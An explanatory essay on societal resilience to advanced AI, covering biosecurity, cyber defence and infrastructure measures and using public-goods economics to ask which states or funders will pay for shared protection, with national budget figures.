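# Who pays for global AI resilience when states compete

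## What AI resilience is and what is spent on it

AI resilience is a society's capacity to avoid, defend against and recover from harm caused by advanced AI, through measures outside the AI models themselves. Such measures include checking sewage for new viruses, fixing security holes before criminals find them, and keeping backup generators in hospitals. They limit the damage when somebody misuses an AI system or when one fails.

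AI resilience has moved quickly from academic papers into the field's reference documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science guided by over 100 experts, has a section on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda from an international group of researchers, makes resilience the final pillar of risk management and gives the work to companies, governments and other stakeholders, which leaves open who pays. This matters because much of the protection crosses borders. A country that stops an outbreak early also protects its neighbours and rivals, and two of the states best able to pay, the United States and China, are competing with each other over AI.

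### Changing the AI or adapting the society

The definition of AI resilience goes back to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes two ways of reducing risk from AI. In the first, developers or regulators change the AI by leaving a dangerous ability out of a model, training the model to refuse harmful requests, or restricting who may use it. The paper calls these capability-modifying interventions. The second is adaptation, in which society takes the AI's capabilities and their spread as given and changes other things to reduce the harm. Resilience is the capacity to keep adapting. Climate policy similarly includes both cutting emissions and building flood defences.

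The case for adaptation rests heavily on falling costs. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, regulators have more developers to watch, perhaps one day including private individuals. Small teams can also cheaply strip the safeguards from any model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, and nobody can recall weights after release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best of these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Restrictions also affect legitimate users, since a filter that withholds virology from bioterrorists withholds it from medical students too.

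Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement safeguards. In a later essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi points to road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept rising. Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones contributed, as did speed limits, awareness campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving. The comparison is somewhat optimistic for AI, since society had most of a century to adjust to cars. Bernardi concedes that AI is spreading faster and into more places.

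### Avoid, defend, remedy

In this framework, harm from AI follows a chain of events. Somebody develops a capability, it diffuses to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. Changes to the AI interrupt development and diffusion, while adaptation addresses the steps from use onward. *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or costlier, *defence* keeps it from doing the initial harm, and *remedy* limits the wider impact.

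Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write each employee of a hospital a convincing personal email meant to extract a password. Avoidance begins before any email goes out. The hospital keeps staff contact details off its public pages, and the police pursue this kind of fraud visibly enough that the criminal expects to be punished. Defence begins when the emails arrive. Spam filters catch some and trained staff recognise others. If only a few employees can open sensitive records, and only with a colleague's approval, one stolen password gives the criminal little access. Remedy is needed if he still manages to lock the patient records and demands a ransom. The hospital rebuilds its systems from offline copies, so it need not pay him, and an insurance or compensation scheme covers some of the losses.

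The boundaries between these labels are not always clear. Bernardi and colleagues class a prison sentence as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because the threat of prison deters people from offending.

Somebody also has to choose among such measures and revisit the choice as AI changes. For this Bernardi and colleagues propose a cycle:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens.
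2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Put the suitable ones in place and measure whether they work, which leads back to the start.

A society is resilient, in this sense, if it can keep this cycle going. The cycle can stall at the third step even when everyone knows the facts, as when governments took decades to act on smoking. Societies have less time to respond to AI. *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (Paris Peace Forum, 2026) reports that national testing institutes found in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the leading models can complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months.

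Other writers define resilience differently, and the definition affects which spending counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. *Building global resilience to AI risks*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, uses the word more narrowly to mean keeping a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one. It calls the earlier layers of protection prevention and response.

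### Biosecurity

AI could help a malicious person design or make a pathogen. Nobody can predict which one, so *The four pillars* argues for defences that work against any engineered pathogen, including types no one has thought of. Zaremba takes the same view in *Resilience in the age of AI*, writing on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit attached to the AI company OpenAI. Under this approach, outbreak detection means looking for anything unusual that spreads, rather than testing only for known pathogens.

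DNA-synthesis screening acts earlier, when a customer orders DNA from a company that makes it. The company checks who the customer is and whether the order contains sequences from dangerous organisms. On 5 November 2026 the White House tied this screening to federal research money. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), by Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the rule. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised.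 The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded laboratories can still buy synthetic nucleic acids from any supplier, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost of screening. Firms that do screen have had to compete with firms that don't. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements may spread screening further, since foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

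The remaining biological measures are physical. Protective equipment lets essential workers keep working during an outbreak, if there is enough of it. The United States has about 50 million such workers, and its national stockpile held about 540 million disposable respirators as of 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* estimates that this would last barely ten days at one respirator per worker per day. Clean indoor air, from purifiers or germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, is even harder to provide at short notice. The essay *Everyday clean air* argues that the equipment must already be in ordinary use, in perhaps a tenth of rooms, for factories and trained installers to exist when a pandemic starts. Its author doubts that fear of a future pandemic will lead to that much use and relies instead on the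 everyday benefit of fewer infections. The last of these measures is to stockpile vaccines and other medicines and to be able to develop new ones fast.

### Cyber defence and infrastructure

Cyber defenders try to find and fix flaws in software before attackers find them. AI has transformed how they find flaws. The Paris Peace Forum reports that Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, identified more than a thousand serious vulnerabilities in everyday software in under a month, including some that human reviewers had missed for over twenty years. Attackers can use similar tools, so finding a flaw does little good unless defenders also fix it. Some projects try to remove whole classes of flaws at once. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, is paying for software that translates programs from the old language C into Rust, which eliminates many errors in how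 programs handle memory.

A fix protects only those who install it. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) therefore propose the rate at which a country's organisations adopt patches as one indicator of its resilience, alongside its supply of security professionals. Large companies can buy what they need, but Zaremba expects other important institutions to find it much harder to put AI-ready defences in place quickly enough. Helping these poorly resourced operators, such as small water utilities and rural hospitals, is the second half of cyber defence.

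Infrastructure hardening starts from the assumption that some attacks will get through. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid. Engineers can also split a network into segments, so they can cut off an infected part while the rest keeps running. Manual fallbacks let staff operate a pump by hand or run a ward on paper while the computers are down, and spare parts speed up repairs after an attack wrecks machinery. Hardening one system alone may achieve little. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights kept running late because airline employees could not get to work by road or rail.

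Little is known about how well these measures would hold up against AI-enabled attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates procedures for responding to cyber incidents as relatively mature but finds little concrete evidence on most other measures in an AI setting. Gandhi and colleagues applied their indicators to Australia and found gaps, for example in medical stockpiles, but they had no benchmark for adequate resilience and so could not tell whether the country was doing well or badly. For the same reason, no one can yet say how much spending would be enough.

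### Public goods and free riders

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is *non-rival* if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. It is *non-excludable* if the provider cannot keep out people who have not paid. These two properties define four kinds of good, and AI resilience includes examples of each.

| | Non-rival: use leaves as much for others | Rival: use leaves less for others |
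|---|---|---|
| **Non-excludable: non-payers benefit too** | *Public good*: a published warning of a new outbreak | *Common-pool resource*: the hours of volunteers who fix free software for all comers |
| **Excludable: the provider can shut non-payers out** | *Club good*: threat reports that circulate only among members | *Private good*: a respirator, a spare transformer |

A public good is both non-rival and non-excludable, and a *global* public good benefits people in many countries. Such goods encourage *free riding*, or benefiting from protection that others pay for. A government that expects its neighbour to fund virus detection can keep its money and still receive the warning. If enough governments reason this way, nobody funds the detection, even though they all want it. A *club good* partly avoids this problem because members can share its cost and exclude non-contributors.

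Some goods fit more than one cell of the table. A respirator is a private good, but its wearer also infects fewer strangers. A report of a software flaw is a public good if the finder publishes the fix and a club good if the finder tells only allies. Governments can choose between these two options, and a government that sees another as a rival has a motive to tell only its allies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes underinvestment in resilience to its diffuse benefits, which give no single party enough reason to pay for it. AI developers also bear only some of the cost of the risks they create. The damage from free riding varies with how contributions combine, because some protection depends on the total effort and some on the weakest or the strongest contributor.

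### The scale of spending

There is no agreed total for spending on AI resilience. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, but AI has no comparable accounts, and inconsistent definitions make them hard to draw up. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme includes research on the safety of the models themselves, much of which Bernardi and colleagues would class as changing the AI rather than building resilience to it. A health ministry that stockpiles vaccines is buying resilience, but it probably records none of that spending under AI.

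Most of the recorded sums are modest. By early 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had awarded seed grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems. The Common Good Cyber Fund, supported by a foundation and several foreign ministries, expected to award at least $3.5 million in 2026. In July the Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy, announced $100 million over five years for technology and security, with critical infrastructure as its first priority. OpenAI's promises are much larger. Its Foundation has pledged $25 billion to resilience and disease research combined, but has not published how the money will be split. In September the company's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion, partly as subsidised access to OpenAI's own products.

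Investment in AI itself is far larger than spending on AI resilience. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.69 billion for 2025, more than double the year before, though the figure includes money spent buying existing firms through mergers and acquisitions.

The best-known comparison comes from the Paris Peace Forum, which estimated in July 2026 that for every $400 a year spent on advancing AI capabilities, roughly $1 goes to philanthropically funded research on AI safety and security. This is at best a rough guide to resilience, because much of that research concerns the models and the estimate leaves out governments and companies. The arithmetic is also loose. The Forum's stated inputs are hundreds of billions of dollars for capabilities and about $200 million for research, and even $200 billion for capabilities would make the ratio one to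 a thousand. Stanford's total for 2025 would make it close to one to three thousand. The Forum blames the way funders allocate money more than any shortage of it, since almost none of the research funding reaches the area where AI and cybersecurity meet. Better allocation would help with that, but it would not settle who pays for the respirators and generators.

There are five main answers to the question of who should pay. Each government could pay for its own country's protection. States could pay into a pooled international fund. AI companies and philanthropists could pay, on the grounds that the companies create much of the risk and have the money. A coalition of willing states could go ahead without the rest. Or governments could restrict the most dangerous AI first. This would lengthen what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability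 first appearing and becoming widely available, and give whoever pays longer to build defences.

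## Why states underfund shared protection

A state that pays for shared protection bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so states tend to buy too little. Economists have worked out how large this shortfall is and when it disappears. Both depend on how unequal the states are and how their contributions combine, so the theory predicts different payers for a vaccine, a software patch and a backup generator.

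### The efficient level and the level a lone state chooses

Most accounts trace the theory of public goods to the American economist Paul Samuelson, who set it out in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* traces the idea further back to John Stuart Mill and the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell.

Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. A respirator protects one wearer at a time, so it is worth buying if that wearer gains more than it costs. A warning about a new virus serves every country at once, so its value is the sum of what all the countries gain from it. They should keep buying more warning until one further unit adds, for all of them together, exactly what it costs. Write MB for marginal benefit, the gain from one more unit, and MC for marginal cost, the price of that unit. Samuelson's condition for *n* states is then:

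MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

A state that decides alone, and counts only its own citizens, follows a different rule:

MBᵢ = MC

Each extra unit of protection usually brings less benefit than the last, so a state acting alone stops buying sooner than states acting together would. The economist Scott Barrett applies this contrast to states in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

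Suppose ten states could share a system that looks for new viruses in sewage, and each gains $0.30 from every dollar that anyone spends on it. Each dollar yields $3 in total, so the states ought to spend it. But the state that pays gets back only $0.30, so nobody pays. If all ten put in a dollar, each would receive $3 of protection, a net gain of $2. Even then, any one state would do better by dropping out, because it would save a dollar and lose only $0.30 of protection. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each state does best by not paying, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had paid.

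The sewage system is a *summation good*, meaning the amount provided is the total of everyone's contributions. The shortfall in such goods grows with the number of states. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian shows this for computer systems that many people maintain. In his model, identical members supply the same total effort however many of them there are, while the amount they ought to supply rises with each new member who benefits.

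A national government can fund shared protection by taxing everyone. No world government can tax states, so they need an arrangement that each prefers to keep. They could agree to pay and to punish any state that stops, but Barrett explains why that gets harder as more states take part. The United States and Canada can each threaten to pollute the Great Lakes again if the other does, and the threat is believable because neither wants to clean up alone. If a hundred states fund outbreak detection and one stops paying, the others could punish it by cutting back the system, but they would lose their own warnings too, so the free rider has little to fear.

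### When one state gains enough to pay alone

Real states differ from one another, unlike the ten in the example. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to justify paying for it alone. Suppose one of the ten states has a much larger population and gains $1.20 from every dollar spent on the sewage system. It will pay without any agreement, because it comes out $0.20 ahead on each dollar. The other nine each gain $0.30 per dollar spent without paying.

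A privileged group still gets too little protection. Each further dollar buys less, so the large state stops spending when its own gain per dollar has fallen from $1.20 to $1. If every state's gain shrinks in proportion, the other nine are by then getting $0.25 each. No state spends the next dollar, even though it would yield $3.25 for the group.

The large state also pays the whole bill. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser predicted in 1966 that large members of alliances would pay a disproportionate share and small ones little or nothing. Barrett reports that larger economies bear a heavier burden in United Nations peacekeeping, even relative to their size. This only weakly supports the prediction, because the UN itself sets higher charges for them.

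The protection of the ozone layer fits the theory better. The United States, Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned chlorofluorocarbons in aerosols in the late 1970s, about a decade before there was a treaty. According to figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency, halving American emissions of these chemicals would have brought the United States benefits 65 times the cost even if no other country had acted. With every country taking part, the American return rose to 170 times the cost. A state willing to pay alone can therefore still have good reason to want others to take part.

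Eradicating smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year, mostly because Americans no longer needed vaccinating. International aid for the campaign totalled $98 million over about ten years, so the United States could have paid all of it and recovered the money within a year. Yet the programme nearly failed for lack of funds, and donors remained slow to give even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. Countries where smallpox was still endemic, most of them poor, paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it at home.

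Barrett thinks the donors held back mainly because they did not understand what they would gain. If he is right, Olson's prediction holds only for states that know how much they would benefit. Few governments could say what they would gain from AI resilience, since they lack even a benchmark for how much is adequate.

### How contributions combine

People's safety sometimes depends on the smallest or largest single contribution rather than on total spending. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described both cases in 1983, and Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, explain the first with his example of a dike around a circular island. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the islander who builds the lowest stretch determines how safe everyone is. The dike is a *weakest-link good*, whose level equals the smallest contribution. In a *best-shot good*, the largest contribution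 sets the level. If several laboratories look for a cure, everyone benefits from the work of the one that gets furthest.

The level of protection equals the sum of states' contributions for a summation good, the smallest contribution for a weakest-link good, and the largest contribution for a best-shot good. Each type of good gives states a different reason to contribute too little.

In the best-shot case a second contributor adds nothing, so at most one state pays. Barrett offers a test for goods that either exist or do not. If the benefit to the state that gains most is greater than the cost, somebody will probably supply the good. Knowledge of how to make polio vaccine passed this test because the United States alone gained more from it than the research cost. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded the work on both main vaccines, and the whole world then used them.

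When a project is worth its cost to a group of states but not to any one of them, they have to pool their money, as European governments did to build the CERN physics laboratory. Other goods are underfunded because they matter only to people who cannot pay. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000, 10% of research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people.

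Free riding on a best-shot good is often harmless in itself. If one country develops a vaccine, the world loses nothing when others don't develop the same one. The loss arises because the country that pays chooses which disease to target and how much effort to make with its own population in mind.

A weakest-link good offers much less temptation to free ride. A state that contributes less than the others lowers its own protection along with theirs, and anything it contributes beyond what the others do is wasted. Each state therefore has reason to match the level it expects from the others, whether that is two or ten. Varian considers the highest of these stable levels the most likely, because all the states prefer it, and shows that they will reach it if they act in turn and can see what the others have done.

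When protection depends on the weakest link, members will sustain no more effort than the least committed member wants. Varian also finds that where members differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because each newcomer may be the member with the highest costs. Systems that depend on total effort become more reliable as they grow, because a newcomer may be able to do the work at the lowest cost.

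Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these ideas in the laboratory and found, as the theory predicts, that free riding was least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. Their participants moved in sequence, which by Varian's reasoning is the arrangement that most favours cooperation on a weakest-link good. But states often have to commit money before they know what others will do, and some could not match the others even if they wanted to.

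### When some states cannot afford their part

Suppose again that ten states share a danger, but this time the least protected state determines how safe all ten are. Each unit of protection that state has is worth $3 to every state, and each state pays $1 per unit for its own protection. Five rich states can afford 10 units each, and five poor ones can afford only 2 each.

If nobody helps the poor states, all ten states stop at 2 units of protection. A rich state that bought a third unit would spend $1 and be no safer. Raising everyone to 10 units would require giving the five poor states $40 in total, enough for 8 more units each. Each rich state would also have to spend $8 to raise its own protection from 2 to 10. The minimum would then rise by 8 units, which is worth $24 to every state, so each rich state would gain $16 before contributing to the $40.

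| Rich states that share the $40 | Net gain of each one that pays | Net gain of each one that does not |
|---|---|---|
| One | –$24 | $16 |
| Two | –$4 | $16 |
| Three | $2.67 | $16 |
| Four | $6 | $16 |
| Five | $8 | (all pay) |

Free riding returns here because each rich state, though unwilling to skimp on its own protection, would like the others to pay for the poor states. If all five rich states share the cost, they gain $8 each. If one leaves the cost to the other four, it gains $16 and they gain $6 each. At least three must pay for the payers to profit. If exactly three pay, none of them can safely withdraw, because the remaining two would lose money if they continued. But every rich state would still prefer to be one of the two that don't pay.

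A rich state's incentive to pay depends heavily on the number of poor states. With only one, the transfer falls to $8, and a single rich state would gain $8 by paying it alone. Likewise, once four of five poor states meet the standard, any rich state would profit from paying for the last. The earlier transfers are harder to fund because raising four or fewer of the five leaves the minimum at 2, so the first donor gains nothing unless others pay for the rest.

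These calculations assume that protection costs the same everywhere and that the money is spent as intended. They also assume that each state considers only its own gain and ignores relative gains, or how its gain compares with a rival's. Even under these favorable assumptions, the rich states need an agreement on who pays.

### Sorting the measures

Pure cases are rare, so Arce and Sandler write of *weaker-link* goods, where the smallest contribution counts most but the others count too, and of *better-shot* goods, where the second-best effort still has some value. The difference matters because free riding can return even between equals. In one of their examples, two countries can each contribute up to two units of a weaker-link good, and each would have a net gain of 4 if both contributed fully. But extra units add less and less, and each country is tempted to rely on the other's contribution.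 They end up with one country contributing a single unit for a net gain of 1, while the other contributes nothing and gains 3.

With that caution, the main resilience measures sort roughly as follows.

| Measure | Nearest class | Likely payer if states do not coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Best-shot | The state or company that relies most on the software |
| Vaccine research | Best-shot | A rich state that fears the disease at home |
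| Detecting outbreaks | Between weakest-link and summation | Each state on its own territory, with gaps in poor ones |
| Installing patches | Weakest-link, with much of the benefit at home | Each operator that can afford it |
| Screening DNA orders | Weakest-link | States that choose to regulate their suppliers or buyers |
| Hardening grids, backup power | Mostly national | Each government, within its means |

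Once one team has found a software flaw and published the fix, nobody needs to find it again. A rich country whose banks and hospitals run the same software as everyone else's may well gain enough to fund the search on its own. But there are many programs to check, and different teams find different flaws, so the security of software as a whole also depends on the total effort. Rich states have little reason to examine programs that only poor countries use, just as they have little reason to develop vaccines for tropical diseases.

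Vaccine research comes closer to the pure best-shot case, though Arce and Sandler call it better-shot. Albert Sabin's oral polio vaccine, for example, was useful even though the world already had Jonas Salk's injected one. Vaccine doses, unlike the research, are private goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) counts the fair distribution of COVID-19 vaccines among the goods that the world undersupplied.

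AI may make both kinds of work cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early signs that it can speed up the development of medical countermeasures and convert vulnerable old code into safer forms. In Barrett's terms, cheaper work lowers C, the cost of providing the good, so more of these goods should be worth providing even for one state acting alone.

Computers on a network can infect one another, and Arce and Sandler use protection against computer viruses as an example of a weaker-link good. The weakest-link description fits best inside a single organisation, where one neglected machine can let an intruder into all the others. It fits less well between countries. A hospital that installs a patch protects its own patients first, whatever hospitals abroad do, so every government has some reason to pay.

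Governments can also compel operators at home. Varian shows that a negligence rule can bring a weakest-link system up to the efficient level. Under this rule, a court sets a standard of care, and an operator who falls short of it pays for the damage that others suffer. Making operators pay for every failure, however careful they were, does not generally achieve the same result. But no court can hold a foreign government to a standard of care, and the threat of a lawsuit will not enable a utility to hire a technician it cannot afford. The $40 example applies to those operators, and someone richer has to pay.

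**DNA screening.** A customer whom one DNA supplier turns away can try another, so the least careful supplier sets the level of protection. Careful suppliers still help somewhat, because they force a malicious buyer to search for longer and perhaps to order from abroad, where the parcel may go through a customs inspection. Only countries with suppliers or machines that print DNA can be weak links, so this gap could be cheaper to close than the patching gap. But the weak link may be a government that could easily afford screening and sees no reason to require it, and a transfer meant for poor countries would not fix that. It may even be inside a rich country, as with the gap that American rules leave for privately funded laboratories.

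Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism in general as a weakest-link good. Each state receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of preventing an attack, and it cannot count on others to prevent one. Barrett concludes that it will therefore tend to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, states will favour remedy over avoidance.

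Outbreak detection is the hardest measure to classify. A new disease can appear anywhere, so a country without laboratories leaves a gap for everyone. But if the disease spreads, it soon reaches countries that do have laboratories, and the world is warned then. The gap therefore delays the warning, and how much the delay matters depends on how fast the disease spreads, which nobody knows in advance.

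Grid hardening mostly benefits the country that pays for it, because a spare transformer or a hospital generator serves the people connected to it. A government therefore has the ordinary reasons to pay and cannot rely on a neighbour to do it instead. There are exceptions, since a failure can cross a border where grids connect, and a good method for restarting a dead grid is useful everywhere. Foreigners might help a poor country buy equipment for reasons of fairness or to protect their trade, but the public-goods argument for doing so is weak.

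Criminals look for the weakest defence, unlike the sea against a dike, and this pushes many of these measures towards the weakest-link class. Varian also models a contest between one defender and one attacker, in which the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. Who prevails depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacks still continue.

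In this very simple model, AI that makes attacks cheaper lowers the attacker's ratio. A state that counts only its own share of a common system's value raises the defender's ratio, because it behaves like a defender with little to lose. Either change can turn a system that deters attackers into one that they attack constantly, so free riding may do far more harm than the loss of a few units of protection in the earlier examples.

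### AI safety and AI resilience compared

Most writing on AI as a public-goods problem concerns the safety of the AI itself. Blomquist and colleagues at Oxford University, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, including several in China, apply the theory most fully. They put standards for assessing AI systems in the summation class, which they call aggregate effort. Such standards need broad participation, as the rules on chlorofluorocarbons did, because developers may otherwise move to countries with lighter rules. Basic monitoring of AI development is a weakest-link good, since an unsafe system built anywhere could endanger everyone. A breakthrough in proving mathematically that software behaves as intended would be a best-shot good.

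Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea of a privileged group to the great powers. A leading AI state might write and enforce safety standards for its own reasons, and the rest of the world would benefit. They are cautious about relying on this, because great powers that act without coordinating may also speed up the race between them. They also caution that calling safety a global public good can suggest that everyone is equally responsible for it, when a few companies and states build the most advanced systems.

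The weak link in resilience may be a rural clinic or a small water utility in a country with no AI industry. In AI safety, it is a developer that cuts corners, and developers able to build dangerous AI are seldom poor, so money can do less about them. Resilience is also easier to share in one respect, because equipment such as respirators does not improve a rival's AI. Safety research often overlaps with research that makes AI more capable, so states are wary of giving it away.

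Acting alone is also less risky for a state that funds resilience than for a company that funds safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats safety as a collective action problem between companies and lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses if everyone defects, little risk to a company that cooperates when others do not, and little advantage in exploiting the cooperation of others. A company that spends an extra six months on testing may lose its market to a competitor that does not, while a state that protects its hospitals when its neighbours do nothing still gets safer hospitals for its money. But states may well trust each other less than companies do, at least when the states are the United States and China.

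States have the least incentive to fund resilience when it requires keeping capacity ready for an emergency. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), the costs of robustness fall on those who must slow development, narrow deployment or invest in standby capacity. Standby capacity is as much a cost of resilience as of safety. A vaccine factory that stands idle between pandemics costs its owner money every year, and other countries have little reason to contribute if they expect to get the doses anyway.

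## The case for national funding

The simplest answer is that each government should pay to protect its own country. A state acting alone spends according to what its own citizens gain. If governments have underestimated that gain, they may have good reason to spend far more, even without a treaty, a common fund or trust in their rivals. The most ambitious argument that they have underestimated it is that resilience is a way to win the competition over AI.

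### Resilience as a way to compete

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, starts from an idea that other researchers had proposed, that states are running five AI races at once:

1. to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people;
2. to put AI to use throughout the economy;
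3. to dominate the worldwide market for AI systems and the technology around them;
4. to gain military and intelligence power from AI;
5. to avoid cutting corners on safety until the result is a disaster.

Most debate concerns the first race, which Jackson compares to a sprint. But the benefits of advanced AI continue to arrive for years after that race is won, and so do harms such as accidents, crime and unrest among workers who lose their jobs. Jackson therefore compares the longer contest to a marathon and measures success in it by *net benefit*, which is benefits minus harms, added up over time.

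Jackson expects accidents to be routine. He relies on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways no designer can foresee. A software failure in 2024 gives an idea of the scale. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair the machines by hand. The estimated cost was about $13 billion.

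He then describes four possible futures. AI brings large benefits in all of them, and only the costs differ.

| Scenario | Costs of AI compared with its benefits | What resilience is worth to a state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much smaller, and incidents stay mostly local | A slightly better return on AI |
| 2 | Somewhat smaller, with some incidents spreading | Perhaps the lead, given enough time |
| 3 | Somewhat larger, with damage spreading across industries and perhaps borders | The difference between a small loss and a small gain |
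| 4 | Far larger, though short of human extinction | Possibly national survival |

Jackson's comparison includes only one number, in an illustration of Scenarios 2 and 3. One state gets advanced AI first, and a second gets it later but is slightly more resilient, so its costs from AI are 5% lower. In both scenarios, the second state ends up ahead. Jackson does not estimate how likely each scenario is or its monetary value.

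### How long overtaking would take

Jackson's graphs have no time scale, but the arithmetic behind them is easy to reconstruct. Suppose AI brings each state benefits of B a year and costs the leader C a year. The latecomer starts T years later and bears costs of 0.95C. It draws level t years after the leader started, when the two totals are equal:

(B − 0.95C)(t − T) = (B − C)t

which gives

t = T × (B − 0.95C) / 0.05C

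A latecomer that starts two years behind catches up after about six and a half years if AI's harms offset 90% of its benefits. It needs 42 years if they offset half the benefits, and 362 years if they offset a tenth. Overtaking is therefore realistic only if AI does nearly as much harm as good.

In Scenario 3 the leader loses money every year, so the latecomer is ahead as soon as it starts. But the latecomer makes a profit only if the costs of AI exceed the benefits by no more than about 5%. Above that, both states lose money, though the latecomer loses it more slowly.

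The illustration shows that a lasting cost advantage, however small, eventually outweighs a fixed head start. Jackson assumes that both states get the same yearly benefits and that neither state's costs ever change. If the leader could use its head start to build better AI, the result might reverse. With costs at 90% of benefits, a leader that earned 4.5% more from AI than the latecomer would never be caught. Jackson also sets aside the possibility that a state sabotages a rival's AI, and assumes that the leader's accidents do not harm the latecomer while it waits, though Jackson concedes in a note that such damage would leave the latecomer with a debt to work off.

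The illustration leaves out the price of resilience, which is its most important omission for the question of who pays. The latecomer gets its 5% advantage for free. If the measures cost more each year than the damage they prevented, the latecomer would have been better off without them. The leader could also buy the same measures, and Jackson advises it to do so.

There are better arguments for national funding than the prospect of overtaking, and Jackson makes several of them. Stronger defences against engineered diseases also help against natural ones, so the money is not wasted if the AI threat never materialises. A government can restore power to a hospital before anyone knows whether a criminal, a foreign state or a malfunctioning AI system cut it off. Many of the measures concern how people use AI, so they need not slow its development. Jackson's examples include limits on how fast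 an AI system may place orders, ways to run infrastructure without AI, and data centres that can shut down one customer's system without disconnecting the rest.

AI resilience measures mostly protect the country that buys them. If a rival responds by buying them too, both countries are safer, which is not true of most competition between states.

### What governments now pay for

Few governments yet see resilience as a source of national advantage. Jackson finds risk management in the American, Chinese and European AI strategies, but none of them presents the ability to cope with AI accidents in this way. China's 15th Five-Year Plan provides for a system to manage risks throughout the life of an AI product. China's AI+ initiative, which the State Council issued in 2025 to spread AI through the economy, adds risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Jackson gives no budget for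 either.

Where governments have published figures, the sums are modest and rarely pay for resilience alone.

| Country | Amount | What it funds |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30 | AI Security Institute |
| Germany | €247.6 million in two budget lines for 2027, up €109 million | Specialist work and IT equipment at the federal cybersecurity office |
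| Germany | No published budget | New AI security institute |
| Italy | Up to €1 billion | AI and cybersecurity companies, through venture capital |
| Canada | About C$27 million | Research programme on AI safety |
| United States | Existing funds | Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws |

The British figures come from DSIT, the country's science and technology ministry. The AI Security Institute mainly tests AI models, and its grants for protecting societal systems are a small part of its work. DSIT has also backed a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, about eight times the institute's annual budget, to build up Britain's own AI industry.

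Germany's spending is rising faster. Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), an analysis by the German digital industry's trade association, shows the two budget lines for the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) growing by a combined 79% in a year, although they cover ordinary cyber threats as well as those from AI. In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council also approved an AI security institute. According to LawAI, a legal research group, it will start as a virtual body with no regulatory powers, drawing on the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. The industry wants more, and Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) calls for at least €100 million over the first two years, on the British model.

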